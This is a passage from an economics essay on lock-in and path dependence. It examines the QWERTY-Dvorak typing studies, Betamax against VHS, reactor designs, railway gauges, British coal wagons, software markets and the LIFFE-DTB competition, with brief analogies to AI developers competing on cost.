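David gave only a few lines of evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak layout. He said that Dvorak typists held most of the speed records, and that the US Navy had found in the 1940s that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis searched several national libraries for the Navy's report and eventually found a copy held by an organisation called Dvorak International.

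According to their account, the Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard for two hours a day. The group started at 32 words a minute and averaged 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY. They started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%.

The report measured the two groups' gains differently. For the Dvorak group, it compared the first test with the last. Three of the QWERTY typists had scored zero on their first test, so for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Because typists improve from test to test, averaging raised the group's starting speed and lowered its final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis worked out from the footnotes that the averaging at the start alone had cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Undoing that averaging closes more than half of the gap between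 the groups.

The typists may not have been comparable either. Those in the Dvorak group were well above average in dexterity but typed far below the Navy's standard, so they had plenty of room to improve whichever keyboard they used. The report gives no such scores for the QWERTY group. It also mentions two earlier trials but dismisses them as unfair.

Dvorak, the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies during the war, ran the experiment and owned the patent on his keyboard. Galbraith and Kay add that the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters after the report, but the Treasury blocked the order.

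Dvorak's earlier studies in schools had similar faults. Time magazine reported that children learned to type twice as fast on his keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis object that he compared pupils at a university's laboratory school with ordinary high school pupils who differed in age, took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. Even in these comparisons, the advantage seemed to shrink as training went on.

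If retraining paid for itself in ten days, it would do so about 23 times in a year, a return of 2,200%. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that every employer with a large typing pool would turn that down. This is a strong argument against a gain of 75%, but a weak one against a gain of 5%.

### Later tests

In the 1950s, the US government considered moving its typists to Dvorak's keyboard and commissioned a test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. The General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956) reported the results. Ten government typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY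 group improved faster, and the Dvorak group was less accurate. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining.

Strong's design matched the decision the government faced, and it included the comparison that most other studies lack. But each group had only ten typists, all with years of QWERTY experience. The study is good evidence about retraining experienced staff but much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn.

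Retraining times were similar in two later trials. Liebowitz and Margolis report that six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6% faster after 104 hours on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists had regained 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours on Dvorak. Neither trial included a second group that practiced on QWERTY for the same number of hours.

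Researchers have also estimated the difference in speed without retraining anyone. They time typists on each pair of letters, or model finger movements, and then calculate a layout's speed for ordinary English text. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated a skilled typist and found Dvorak 5.4% faster. They cite estimates of 2.6% by Robin Kinkead and 11% by Stuart Card and Thomas Moran.

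Norman and Fisher argue that the gap is small because typists are quicker when successive letters fall to different hands. QWERTY gives the left hand 57% of the work and uses the middle row too little. But to stop the metal bars from clashing, Sholes had moved letters that often follow one another far apart, and this also makes the hands alternate more.

Dvorak's advantage may be larger for people who type with one hand, since they don't benefit from the alternation between hands in Sholes's QWERTY layout. Anson, Simpson and colleagues compared layouts for these typists, controlling for earlier experience of QWERTY. Those using one-handed Dvorak layouts were faster from the start, and their lead grew with practice.

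Norman and Fisher also found that a little familiarity favours an incumbent. They recruited twelve students who said they couldn't type, and had them try QWERTY, two alphabetical layouts and a random one for ten minutes each. The students managed 13 words a minute on QWERTY and fewer than 8 on the others. The QWERTY test came first and on different equipment, so the comparison is rough, but the most likely reason for the gap is that almost everyone at a university had used a typewriter before. A better layout would therefore look worse than QWERTY in its first ten minutes, even to people who thought they couldn't type.

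### Who could gain by switching

Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and makes the typist faster by the percentage in the table. Each hour of typing then saves that percentage of an hour. The full-time typist types for 2,000 hours a year, and the office worker types for 40 minutes a day, 250 working days a year.

| Gain in speed | Hours of typing needed to repay 100 hours | Full-time typist | Office worker |
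|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 3,850 | 1.9 years | 23 years |
| 5.4% | 1,850 | 11 months | 11 years |
| 11% | 910 | 5 to 6 months | 5 to 6 years |
| 40% | 250 | 6 weeks | 18 months |

For an office worker, a gain of a few percent isn't worth the trouble. The case for retraining a full-time typist seems stronger than Liebowitz and Margolis allow, because a gain of 5.4% would make up for the time within a year. However, the table overstates Dvorak's advantage, because 100 hours weren't quite enough to restore the old speed in Strong's test, and the same practice on QWERTY would also have made the typist faster. The Navy's QWERTY group gained 28% from extra training, several times what the layout seems to add, although those typists had started out very slow.

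Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so they could benefit from Dvorak from the first day. Converting a typewriter cost about $5 in the 1930s. For a typist earning $20 a week, a gain of 2.6% was worth about 50 cents a week and would have paid for the conversion in ten weeks. But a beginner who learned Dvorak would be slow at her next job if the office used QWERTY, and typing schools taught the layout most offices used. If the market missed a worthwhile change, it was probably a joint move by schools, manufacturers and employers to teach new typists Dvorak. Strong's test can't show whether this would have been worthwhile, because all his typists already knew QWERTY.

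The personal computer removed the cost of converting the machine, since users can change the layout in software, but few have done so. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak offers too little to be worth the effort, and the table supports the same conclusion for anyone who already types.

### The layout on its first machine

David argued that the industry standardised on a worse layout. The economist Neil Kay argued in 2013 that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for the machine it was made for. Sholes's typewriter had 44 typebars hanging in a ring, and bars next to each other were the likeliest to jam. With 26 letters, some had to be neighbours, so Sholes chose neighbours that seldom occur together in English, such as F and V.

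Galbraith and Kay report that Kay tested this by counting how often two successive letters in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, belonged to neighbouring bars. It happened 146 times with QWERTY and would have happened 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout on the same machine. At 30 words a minute, a QWERTY typist would risk a jam about every half hour, and a Dvorak typist every two minutes. Jams that frequent would have cancelled any gain in finger speed.

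QWERTY began as the better option and fell to a disadvantage later, when typewriters that let typists see the text as they typed replaced the old design. Remington kept making the old kind until 1915. The newer machines could still jam, though for a different reason.

Galbraith and Kay treat QWERTY as a clever business strategy. Sholes's 1878 patent shows the layout in a drawing but makes no claim about it, and hundreds of surviving letters between the inventors hardly mention it. Galbraith and Kay infer that the partners were protecting a trade secret. That is possible, but the inventors may also have written little about the layout because they thought it unimportant, and Galbraith and Kay themselves describe it as one technical fix among many. The letters show that Sholes cared a great deal about speed, which counts against the popular story that he arranged the keys to slow typists down.

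They also argue that QWERTY is still an efficient layout today, because it makes the hands alternate on most of the most common letter groups. They checked this using only the ten most frequent pairs and the five most frequent triples, which is a very small sample. In Norman and Fisher's simulation, which used ordinary text, Dvorak did better than QWERTY.

### Whether the market made a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak, and that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. In the terms of their later work on the three degrees of path dependence, nobody has shown that QWERTY's dominance is an avoidable error.

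David declined for years to argue about typing tests, then responded in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999). He argues that path dependence doesn't require a bad outcome, because history can also decide between two equally good ones. A "historical accident" can be any choice made for reasons unconnected with the consequences that matter later, even if it was neither random nor foolish. By this definition, Kay's evidence supports David on path dependence while weakening his claim about quality. Sholes arranged the letters to suit a ring of typebars, and laptops still use that arrangement a century after the ring disappeared. Galbraith and Kay mention that Sholes could have swapped V and J and still kept jams rare. If he had, the two letters would probably still be swapped today.

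David also disagrees about the burden of proof. He thinks it falls on those who say the market found the best option, because theory gives no reason to presume this where network effects and learning are strong. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David calls this argument circular because it assumes that markets correct any mistake they make.

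He is right that private profit and social benefit can differ, since a company loses what it spent on training a typist who leaves. But a company that owns the machines and trains the staff can switch keyboards without waiting for anyone else. So its failure to switch is fair evidence against a gain of 40%, though it is almost no evidence about a gain of 5%.

Part of the disagreement over QWERTY is about definitions. The economist Lewin describes lock-in as the claim that an outcome is socially inferior to an alternative that is, or was, available. Liebowitz and Margolis look mainly at the alternatives available now and include the cost of switching, and by that standard keeping QWERTY is sensible. The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes keeping a standard as an equilibrium, but not an efficient one, when the gain from switching is smaller than the cost. Both descriptions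 fit a keyboard that is 5% slower and takes 100 hours to replace. According to Galbraith and Kay, Arthur has described the argument over QWERTY as part of a proxy war about the role of government in the economy, which would help explain why people have argued for so long over such a small difference.

### A small penalty that lasted

Nearly everyone's figures are compatible with QWERTY having been a few percent worse and having kept its place for about a century. An incumbent that much worse can evidently last if each user has spent 100 hours learning to use it. Buying those users out would also be harder than in the earlier example of ten users, where paying the first three was enough to tip the market, because the last typist would need as much retraining as the first. Kinkead put the number of typists or machines at 20 million in 1975, and 100 hours for each would take two billion hours.

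Path dependence protected the QWERTY layout but not Remington, the firm that introduced it. Competitors copied the layout at little cost, and a Remington typist could then work on any of their machines. An AI developer whose customers have learned to use its system is in the same position if a lower-cost rival's system responds to the same instructions. The customers' skills would help preserve that way of giving instructions, but the developer would still have to compete on price.

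QWERTY's penalty also fell on every office alike. As Alchian's argument implies, competition can't select between firms on a cost they all bear equally. A firm that switched to Dvorak would have saved a few percent on typing, a small part of its total costs, so the saving was unlikely to drive any competitor out of business. A value overhead that one developer bears and its rival doesn't is much more exposed to competitive selection.

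The QWERTY case can't show whether a standard would last against a much better rival, because no keyboard has been reliably shown to be 20% or 40% better for ordinary typists. The Navy study seemed to show a gain that large, and without it the record contains no example of typists refusing a big improvement. At a gain of 40%, a full-time typist would recover the cost of retraining in six weeks, and a single employer could retrain its typists without waiting for anyone else to switch.

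## The historical record: video recorders, nuclear reactors and railway gauges

After the keyboard, the most famous supposed case of lock-in is the home video recorder, but it is more useful as an example of an early leader losing its place. In the popular version, Sony's Betamax had the better picture but lost through bad luck to VHS, a format from the Japanese company JVC. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out in Reason that this is a strange example of a market stuck with whatever came first, because Betamax came first. Nuclear reactors and railway gauges are better candidates for a leader that kept its place despite a disadvantage.

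### Betamax against VHS

Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, and JVC brought out VHS in October 1976. The two machines used much the same technology, but neither could play the other's cassettes. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, give the number of machines produced in each format.

| Year | Betamax | VHS | Betamax's share |
|---|---|---|---|
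| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 34% |
| 1984 | 6,042,000 | 23,464,000 | 20% |
| 1986 | 1,106,000 | 29,553,000 | 4% |

Production of Betamax machines grew every year until 1984, even as the format lost the market to VHS. Its head start was also smaller than it seemed. By the end of 1977, Sony and its partners had made 170,000 more machines than the VHS firms, about six weeks' output for the whole industry in 1978, and nearly all customers had yet to buy a recorder.

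VHS drew ahead partly because more companies sold it. Sony prepared its factories for Betamax before it asked other manufacturers to adopt the format, and it refused to make machines for them to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony turned it down. JVC, though much smaller, supplied machines to Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and several large European brands, and it let its partners help improve the design. By 1984, about 40 companies were selling VHS machines and 12 were selling Betamax. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, had more than half of Japan's capacity for making video recorders by 1978.

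Sony's refusal put it at a disadvantage much like a value overhead, although its reasons were commercial. It wanted to keep control of its product and its name, and it lost distribution as a result. An AI developer that lets other companies resell its system only if they keep its safeguards could lose distribution in the same way, even if the safeguards added nothing to the cost of producing an answer.

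Liebowitz and Margolis offer a simpler explanation, that VHS was better at what buyers wanted. The first Betamax cassettes recorded for one hour, too short for most films, and the first VHS cassettes recorded for two. Sony reached two hours in March 1977. A month earlier, the American television maker RCA had asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game, which takes about three hours. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and had a four-hour version in about two months. Sony didn't beat that until March 1979.

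Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that playing time mattered. Cusumano and colleagues give it less weight, because each side usually copied the other's new features within months. But by their own dates VHS recorded for longer than Betamax throughout 1978, the year it took the lead, and its distributors used the difference to make Betamax look deficient.

There is little evidence that the worse format won. Cusumano and colleagues think Betamax may have had the better picture. Liebowitz and Margolis cite four comparisons in the magazine Consumer Reports. VHS won two, Betamax won one, and the other found no difference. According to Puffert, Liebowitz later added that the larger VHS cassette was a permanent advantage. It held more tape, so for the same playing time the tape could run faster and record a better picture.

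### How much the network effect contributed

Film rental, the usual source of increasing returns in accounts of the video recorder market, came too late to explain VHS's early lead over Betamax. Arthur argued that VHS won because shops stocked more films in the format that more people owned, and people bought the format with more films. But in the late 1970s, three-quarters of American owners bought no recorded tapes. They used their machines to record television, and blank cassettes in either format would do for that. Rental took off in the 1980s, when VHS already made up about two-thirds of production. Rental then drove Betamax out of the market, where it might otherwise have survived as a second format.

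An earlier bandwagon formed among manufacturers. After RCA chose VHS in 1977, General Electric, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes also adopted the format within months because they expected RCA's choice to dominate the American market. Katz and Shapiro modelled this kind of self-fulfilling expectation among buyers.

Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, found that the network effect played a significant part in the contest between VHS and Betamax. Ohashi also estimated that Betamax would probably have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had pushed its machines aggressively at the start.

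Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, studied American sales of VHS and Betamax video recorders from 1981 to 1988. In each year, the network advantage of VHS explained at least 70% to 87% of the logarithm of the ratio between the two formats' sales. In 1984, VHS outsold Betamax by four to one. Without its network advantage, it would have led by only about 1.5 to one if that advantage explained 70% of the logarithm, and by about 1.2 to one if it explained 87%. In the early 1980s, the advantage came mainly from an expectation that VHS would grow faster.

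These estimates depend on the models' assumptions about why people bought one format or the other, and no experiment can check them. They do fit the order of events, in which VHS gained a modest lead through its partners and playing time before the network effect made that lead overwhelming. In a companion paper, *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, Park (2004) found no point at which the lead of VHS became irreversible. Sony's attempts to recover only interrupted Betamax's decline, but a large enough advantage over VHS could have reversed it. How large an advantage Sony needed depended on the gap in machines already sold and on buyers' expectations.

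VHS kept its place until the DVD arrived. Americans spent $4.6 billion on DVDs in 2001, according to the Independent Institute, an American think tank, and DVD sales passed sales of VHS cassettes for the first time. Four times as many households still had a video recorder as had a DVD player. The installed base gave VHS little protection because a household could put a DVD player next to its recorder and keep playing its old tapes. Suppliers had also agreed on a common DVD format from the start, so buyers didn't have to guess which format would win.

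JVC invented VHS, the winning video format, but earned little on its investment because it had shared the technology so openly, according to a teaching case from New York University's Stern School of Business.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant, which carries the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, while Britain and France built early reactors that used graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water designs.

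Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors owe their dominance largely to their early start. The US Navy chose them for submarines, which need a compact reactor, and the Navy worries less about cost than an electricity company does. During the Cold War, the American government wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology quickly. As Puffert summarises the argument, speed mattered more politically than finding the most efficient design, and engineers adapted the submarine reactor for power stations.

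Public money paid for much of what followed. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) puts the Atomic Energy Commission's share of all federal research spending at about 20% just after the Second World War and about 10% by the early 1960s. The commission spent around 40% of its research money on power reactors, or roughly 8% and later 4% of all federal research spending. Congress also protected reactor owners against part of the cost of an accident. Through 2005, that protection was worth at least as much as the commission spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, although the department regards the estimate as highly uncertain.

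These sums cover every type of reactor, so we can't tell from them how far the government favoured light water. They made nuclear power attractive to electricity companies, and each order for a light-water reactor added to experience with that design.

Such experience can shut out a rival. Suppose the first light-water reactor costs 100, the first reactor of another design would cost 90, and for either design each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%. If the other design arrives after eight light-water reactors have been built, its first reactor costs 90, while the next light-water reactor costs about 72. If companies then built the two designs in equal numbers, each of the first seven reactors of the new design would cost more than the matching light-water reactor, by 45 in total, and the eighth would cost the same. A company that wants only one reactor has no reason to buy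 any of those seven.

Cowan argues on scientific and engineering grounds that other reactor designs might have been better if they had received as much development. This is hard to test because none of them did. Liebowitz and Margolis object to a similar claim about electric cars because nobody can prove or refute a statement about what engineers would know today if they had spent the last century on something else. That objection is a little too strong for reactors, since Canada, Britain and France built the alternatives. But these national programmes had different fuel supplies and amounts of experience, so their costs can't settle which design would have been cheapest after equal development. The penalty for adopting the dominant design is therefore unknown and could be zero.

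An incumbent reactor design can benefit because nobody knows how much better a rival design would be after the first twenty were built until someone builds them. An AI system gets much less of this protection, because a customer can try a rival's system in an afternoon.

### Railway gauges

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. More than half of the world's railway routes use 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert traces this to the British engineer George Stephenson, who had worked with that gauge early in his career on a small group of horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America. A rival team had bid for the contract with a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

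The increasing returns come from through traffic. A train can run on to a neighbouring line only if the gauges match, so new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. The need to match also explains why the gauge has outlasted the track and rolling stock of the early nineteenth century, none of which is still in use. Railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new rail or wheel has to fit the equipment already there.

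Engineers have usually thought a broader gauge would be better. Many would choose one today if starting afresh, but they don't consider the gain worth the cost of conversion. The loss from using Stephenson's gauge therefore seems real but modest. Puffert thinks having several gauges has cost much more. By the 1870s, North American railways had six gauges in wide use. Builders of local lines had not foreseen long-distance traffic, and the technical arguments kept changing. From the late 1830s, locomotive builders wanted more room between the wheels, which led to a wave of broad gauges. Better locomotive designs soon removed most of that advantage. In the 1860s, engineers turned to narrow gauges, which could follow sharper curves and needed fewer bridges and tunnels.

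Many of these breaks disappeared once through traffic became valuable. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for over half a century, until 1892. In North America, companies merged into larger systems or cooperated with their neighbours. The best-known case is the southern United States, where railways with a gauge of 5 feet agreed on a date to change. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, their crews moved one rail three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough for standard trains to use. The common date removed the risk that a company would convert alone and cut itself off from its southern neighbours.

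Differences in gauge lasted where a region's network had already grown large before anyone saw the value of conversion. Australia and Argentina still have three gauges each, and the gauge still changes at the French–Spanish border. Spain's gauge became more costly as its economy became more integrated with the rest of Europe's, but the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion prevented a change.

### Half the cost, for decades

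British coal wagons are better evidence than the railway gauge that a market can keep an inferior arrangement. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, though the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as early as 1915. Puffert reports a calculation by the historian Scott that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned a social return of about 24%.

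Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons because they let coal users take small deliveries without paying for road haulage. Scott replied that few users benefited from this. Van Vleck's estimate of the possible savings was lower because it assumed the existing rules and ownership would stay in place.

Those rules were a large part of the problem. Collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, and a railway had to carry even antiquated ones at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The railway would also have saved little until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone, so its own return from replacing them was too low. The remedy followed quickly once the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War. Puffert leaves open whether this was an avoidable error in the sense of Liebowitz and Margolis, since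 Scott didn't work out what it would have cost to change the rules sooner.

### Penalty, switching cost and coordination

| Incumbent | Size of the penalty | Cost of switching | Who could coordinate a change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax | Small: shorter playing time | None for first-time buyers, the great majority | JVC and Matsushita | Lost its lead within three years |
| Light-water reactors | Unknown, possibly zero | Several expensive early reactors | A government willing to pay for them | Still dominant |
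| Stephenson's gauge | Modest | New track and wheels across connected lines | National railways, or many companies together | Still dominant |
| Southern US gauge | Large for through traffic | Moving one rail three inches and adjusting the wheels | The companies, by agreement | Changed in two days |
| Spanish gauge | Growing with foreign trade | About $5 billion | A national government | Still in use when Puffert wrote |
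| British coal wagons | Over half of operating costs | New wagons, plus compensation | Nobody until nationalisation | Lasted until after the war |

The size of the penalty is a poor predictor of the outcome. Betamax was about as good as its rival and lost its lead almost at once, while the most wasteful arrangement in the table survived for decades. Coordination explains more, since a single owner or an agreement ended the use of the coal wagons and the southern gauge, but it isn't sufficient. Spain's government could have ordered a new gauge, but the cost was too high, and governments that could have paid for other reactors didn't know whether these would be better. The six cases differ in too many ways to show how much each measure matters separately.

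An AI developer with lower costs that wants to replace the leader is in a position more like Matsushita's than a British railway's. It can set its own prices, build its own capacity and sign up partners without anyone's consent. The coal wagons lasted because the companies that would have gained from a change couldn't make that change alone. Customers who can switch one at a time don't have that problem, unless they need to use the same system as each other.

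### What famous cases leave out

These examples are not a random sample. Historians write about the keyboard and the railway gauge because they are old, odd and still in use. Suppose 100 products with a 10% cost disadvantage led their markets in 1950, and 90 of them lost their place within ten years. Someone looking today for curious old standards will find some of the ten that kept their lead, and may conclude that an early lead is very hard to break.

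Critics of lock-in choose their examples selectively too. The list Liebowitz and Margolis give in Reason, like Weyl and White's list of fallen leaders, contains only incumbents that lost: mainframes to personal computers, typewriters to computers, and the operating system CP/M to DOS and then Windows. Some of these replacements were also so much better than what they replaced that we can learn little from them about whether a rival with a 10% advantage could displace a leader.

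Selection also affects which survivors people argue about. Nobody debates lock-in when a leader stayed in front because it was clearly the best, so suspected mistakes are more common among the famous cases than in the economy as a whole. Case histories can still show that a mechanism operated and what ended it. To learn how often an early lead lasts, a researcher would have to list the leading products of some past year, regardless of how they fared later, and track them all.

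## Statistical studies of markets and cities

Studying whole markets avoids some of the bias that comes from studying only famous cases. Researchers still have to judge which product was better without using sales, because otherwise the better product wins by definition. Several economists have done this using magazine reviews, trading fees, physical output and access to the sea. Their results differ partly because customers in some markets choose again every few years and in others almost never do.

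### Nineteen software markets

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) followed 19 markets for personal-computer products, including word processors, web browsers and microprocessors, mostly between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. To measure quality, they had two trained raters turn each year's magazine reviews into a score from 2 to 10. Most of their sales figures came from a market research firm.

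Tellis and colleagues found that the average leader kept its place for only 3.8 years. They counted 34 occasions when one brand overtook another in market share. In 30 of them (88%), the overtaking brand already had better reviews or gained them that year.

That figure is based only on brands that succeeded. For a leader with higher costs, the more useful figure is how often a leader falls once a better rival appears, and the study's counts allow a rough estimate. Smaller brands that overtook a larger one on quality went on to overtake it in sales in 23 cases and failed to in ten. In four of those ten, the data ended too early to tell. In the other six, the better brand was very small or soon lost its quality lead.

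The change took years even when it came:

| Leader and the product that replaced it | Rival ahead in reviews | Rival ahead in sales |
|---|---|---|
| WordStar, replaced by WordPerfect | 1985 | 1989 |
| Managing Your Money, replaced by Quicken | 1988 | 1990 |
| Lotus, replaced by Excel | 1989 | 1993 |
| WordPerfect, replaced by Microsoft Word | 1991 | 1993 |

Tellis and colleagues estimate that buyers replaced their software about every three years. Better browsers and personal finance programs took the lead within that time. Better word processors, spreadsheets and desktop publishing programs, whose users often exchange files, typically took four years. This suggests that network effects delayed the better product by a year or two.

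Liebowitz and Margolis had reached a similar view in *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999), which also compared magazine reviews with sales. They noted that Excel and Word led on Apple's Macintosh well before they led on the PC, so Microsoft's ownership of the PC's operating system can't fully explain their success. Microsoft also failed where its product was worse, as with Microsoft Money, which entered in 1991 with poorer reviews than Quicken and had still not overtaken it when the data ended in 1997.

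### How many buyers judge for themselves

Tellis and colleagues think a small group of well-informed buyers explains these results. These buyers try new products early and talk about them, and everyone else copies their colleagues. Network effects can then help the better product, because each informed buyer who adopts it makes it more attractive to others. Tellis and colleagues argue that the better product wins whenever a market contains both informed buyers and copiers, though more slowly if many buyers copy.

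This seems too optimistic. Suppose everyone uses the incumbent's product and replaces it every three years, and then a better rival appears. Some buyers choose on quality, and each of the others buys whatever most of three randomly chosen colleagues use.

| Buyers who choose on quality | Rival's share after one round of buying | After two | After three | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 45% | 60% | Takes nearly the whole market |
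| 15% | 15% | 20% | 24% | Passes half after ten rounds, about 30 years |
| 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% | Stalls at about 17% |

In this example, if fewer than one buyer in nine compares products independently, the incumbent keeps most of the market forever, even though some customers know that the rival is better and everyone is free to switch. An incumbent's safety can therefore depend less on the size of its lead than on how many of its customers compare products.

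### Doubts about the software result

In *Quality May Not Win*, one of several commentaries published alongside the paper, Ratchford (2009) pointed out that the study's sample includes only products that firms launched. A firm that thought a leader's network too strong to overcome would have stayed out, so the sample leans towards markets where a challenger had a good chance. Ratchford's counterexample is operating systems, where DOS and then Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being clearly better than the Macintosh or Linux. Tellis and colleagues treated the PC and the Macintosh as separate markets, so their data leave out the competition between them, where network effects were probably strongest.

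The quality scores may also reflect a brand's success, since the heading for the top score on the scale Tellis and colleagues gave their raters begins "A market leader". They tested for this and found that a brand's market share didn't help to predict its next reviews, while its reviews did help to predict its market share the next year. Peter Rossi, an econometrician, replied in a commentary printed with Ratchford's that a weather forecast also helps to predict the weather without causing it.

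Rossi also disputed the claim that quality mattered more than the network, because in one regression the coefficient on the network was almost twice the one on quality. But the two variables use different scales. When Tellis and colleagues put them on a common scale, the effect of quality in that regression was 0.345 and the effect of the network 0.197. Both therefore mattered, and quality seems to have mattered more in this sample. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the analysis on American video games from 1995 to 2007 and concluded that the balance between the two depends on the stage of a product generation's life.

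The main weakness of the study by Tellis and colleagues, when applied to an incumbent with higher costs, is its treatment of price. They had good price data for only nine of the 19 markets, and in one regression the more expensive brands sold more, which they attribute to how they combined the data. The study is therefore useful evidence about an overhead that makes a product worse, but not much help with one that makes it more expensive. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan, in another of the commentaries, cite laboratory markets in which a better platform lost because it charged too much. They also note that a leader can spend its profits on improving its product, as Microsoft did after its poor first web browser. An incumbent could offset an overhead this way, but only while its lead remained profitable.

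### Two exchanges and one contract

Price was much easier to observe in the contest over the Bund future, a contract to buy or sell long-term German government bonds at a fixed price on a later date. The London exchange LIFFE introduced it in September 1988. In November 1990 the Frankfurt exchange DTB launched an essentially identical contract. LIFFE's traders shouted their orders on a trading floor, while DTB's traders used computers.

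Traders care about liquidity, the ability to buy or sell a large amount without moving the price. A market with more trading is usually more liquid, and this gave LIFFE a network effect. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) describes DTB's first days as very disappointing. In 1991 the leading German banks with a stake in DTB promised to stand ready to trade there, and DTB's share rose to almost 20%. It reached about 30% by 1992 and then hardly changed for four years.

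DTB's share started rising again at the end of 1996, and by the last quarter of 1997 the two exchanges were level. By mid-July 1998 LIFFE had clearly lost the contract. It had kept about 70% of the trading for four years, then lost its majority in about one year and nearly all the rest within the next nine months.

LIFFE was the more expensive exchange in several respects. Between November 1990 and March 1999 its fee averaged 0.94 German marks per contract, compared with 0.52 at DTB. Its floor trading also needed an extra broker to carry out each order. However, DTB required larger deposits from traders, paid no interest on them and, until the end of 1997, charged new members 102,000 marks to join.

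Cantillon and Yin (2010), in *Competition between Exchanges*, studied when 518 trading firms joined or left LIFFE and DTB. They estimated how much DTB would have had to cut its fee to compensate a typical firm for trading in a thinner market than LIFFE's.

| January | Cut in DTB's fee needed to offset LIFFE's lead, in marks per contract |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 0.24 |
| 1993 | 0.29 |
| 1995 | 0.71 |
| 1997 | 0.71 |
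| 1998 | 0.04 |
| 1999 | None: DTB could have charged 3.30 more |

The fee cut DTB needed in January 1997 to offset LIFFE's greater liquidity was larger than DTB's average fee, so the typical firm would have preferred LIFFE even if trading on DTB had been free. LIFFE's advantage had grown since 1993, although market shares had barely moved, because the whole market was expanding and the gap in the number of contracts was widening with it. Within another year the advantage was almost gone, so an incumbent that had based its cost plans on its position at the start of 1997 would have been badly wrong.

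The estimates come from firms' decisions about exchange membership, but a firm could trade on an exchange through a broker without joining it. Cantillon and Yin also mark the draft as incomplete, so the direction of these figures deserves more confidence than their size.

### Why the Bund moved

In their 2007 draft, Cantillon and Yin attributed DTB's growth mostly to deregulation. At first, only firms with an office in Germany could trade on DTB. A European directive that came into force in January 1996 let firms anywhere in the European Union trade on it from their own screens, and American regulators gave similar permission the following month. DTB grew mainly by adding firms that had not been members of LIFFE.

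The 2010 draft, which replaces the earlier one, finds that deregulation mattered little. Cantillon and Yin simulated a decade in which joining DTB stayed as difficult as it had been at the start, and the predicted number of members hardly changed. In a second simulation, DTB never charged its admission fee and reached half of all memberships at least a year and a half earlier. Both simulations leave out the feedback in which more members produce more trading, which attracts more members, so they probably understate the effects.

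In the simulations, letting firms belong to both exchanges (multi-homing) slowed the newcomer, DTB, although it might have been expected to help. DTB would have reached half of all memberships almost four years sooner if firms had been allowed only one. Multi-homing also gave firms a reason to keep their LIFFE membership, which preserved LIFFE's liquidity. A leader may therefore lose its place more slowly when its customers can use a rival as well than when they have to choose.

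Cantillon and Yin acknowledge that they explain membership but not the timing of the final collapse. Some popular explanations don't fit well. After accounting for other differences, they found no sign that German firms favoured DTB out of loyalty. A difference in fees can't explain the last months either, because both exchanges waived their fees in a price war that began in September 1997. By then DTB offered nearly the same liquidity, so the main reason for staying with LIFFE had gone. According to preliminary results in the 2010 draft, DTB may also have gained because firms came to see the exchanges as less different from each other and because the mix of trading firms shifted in its favour.

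### Towns that stayed where they were

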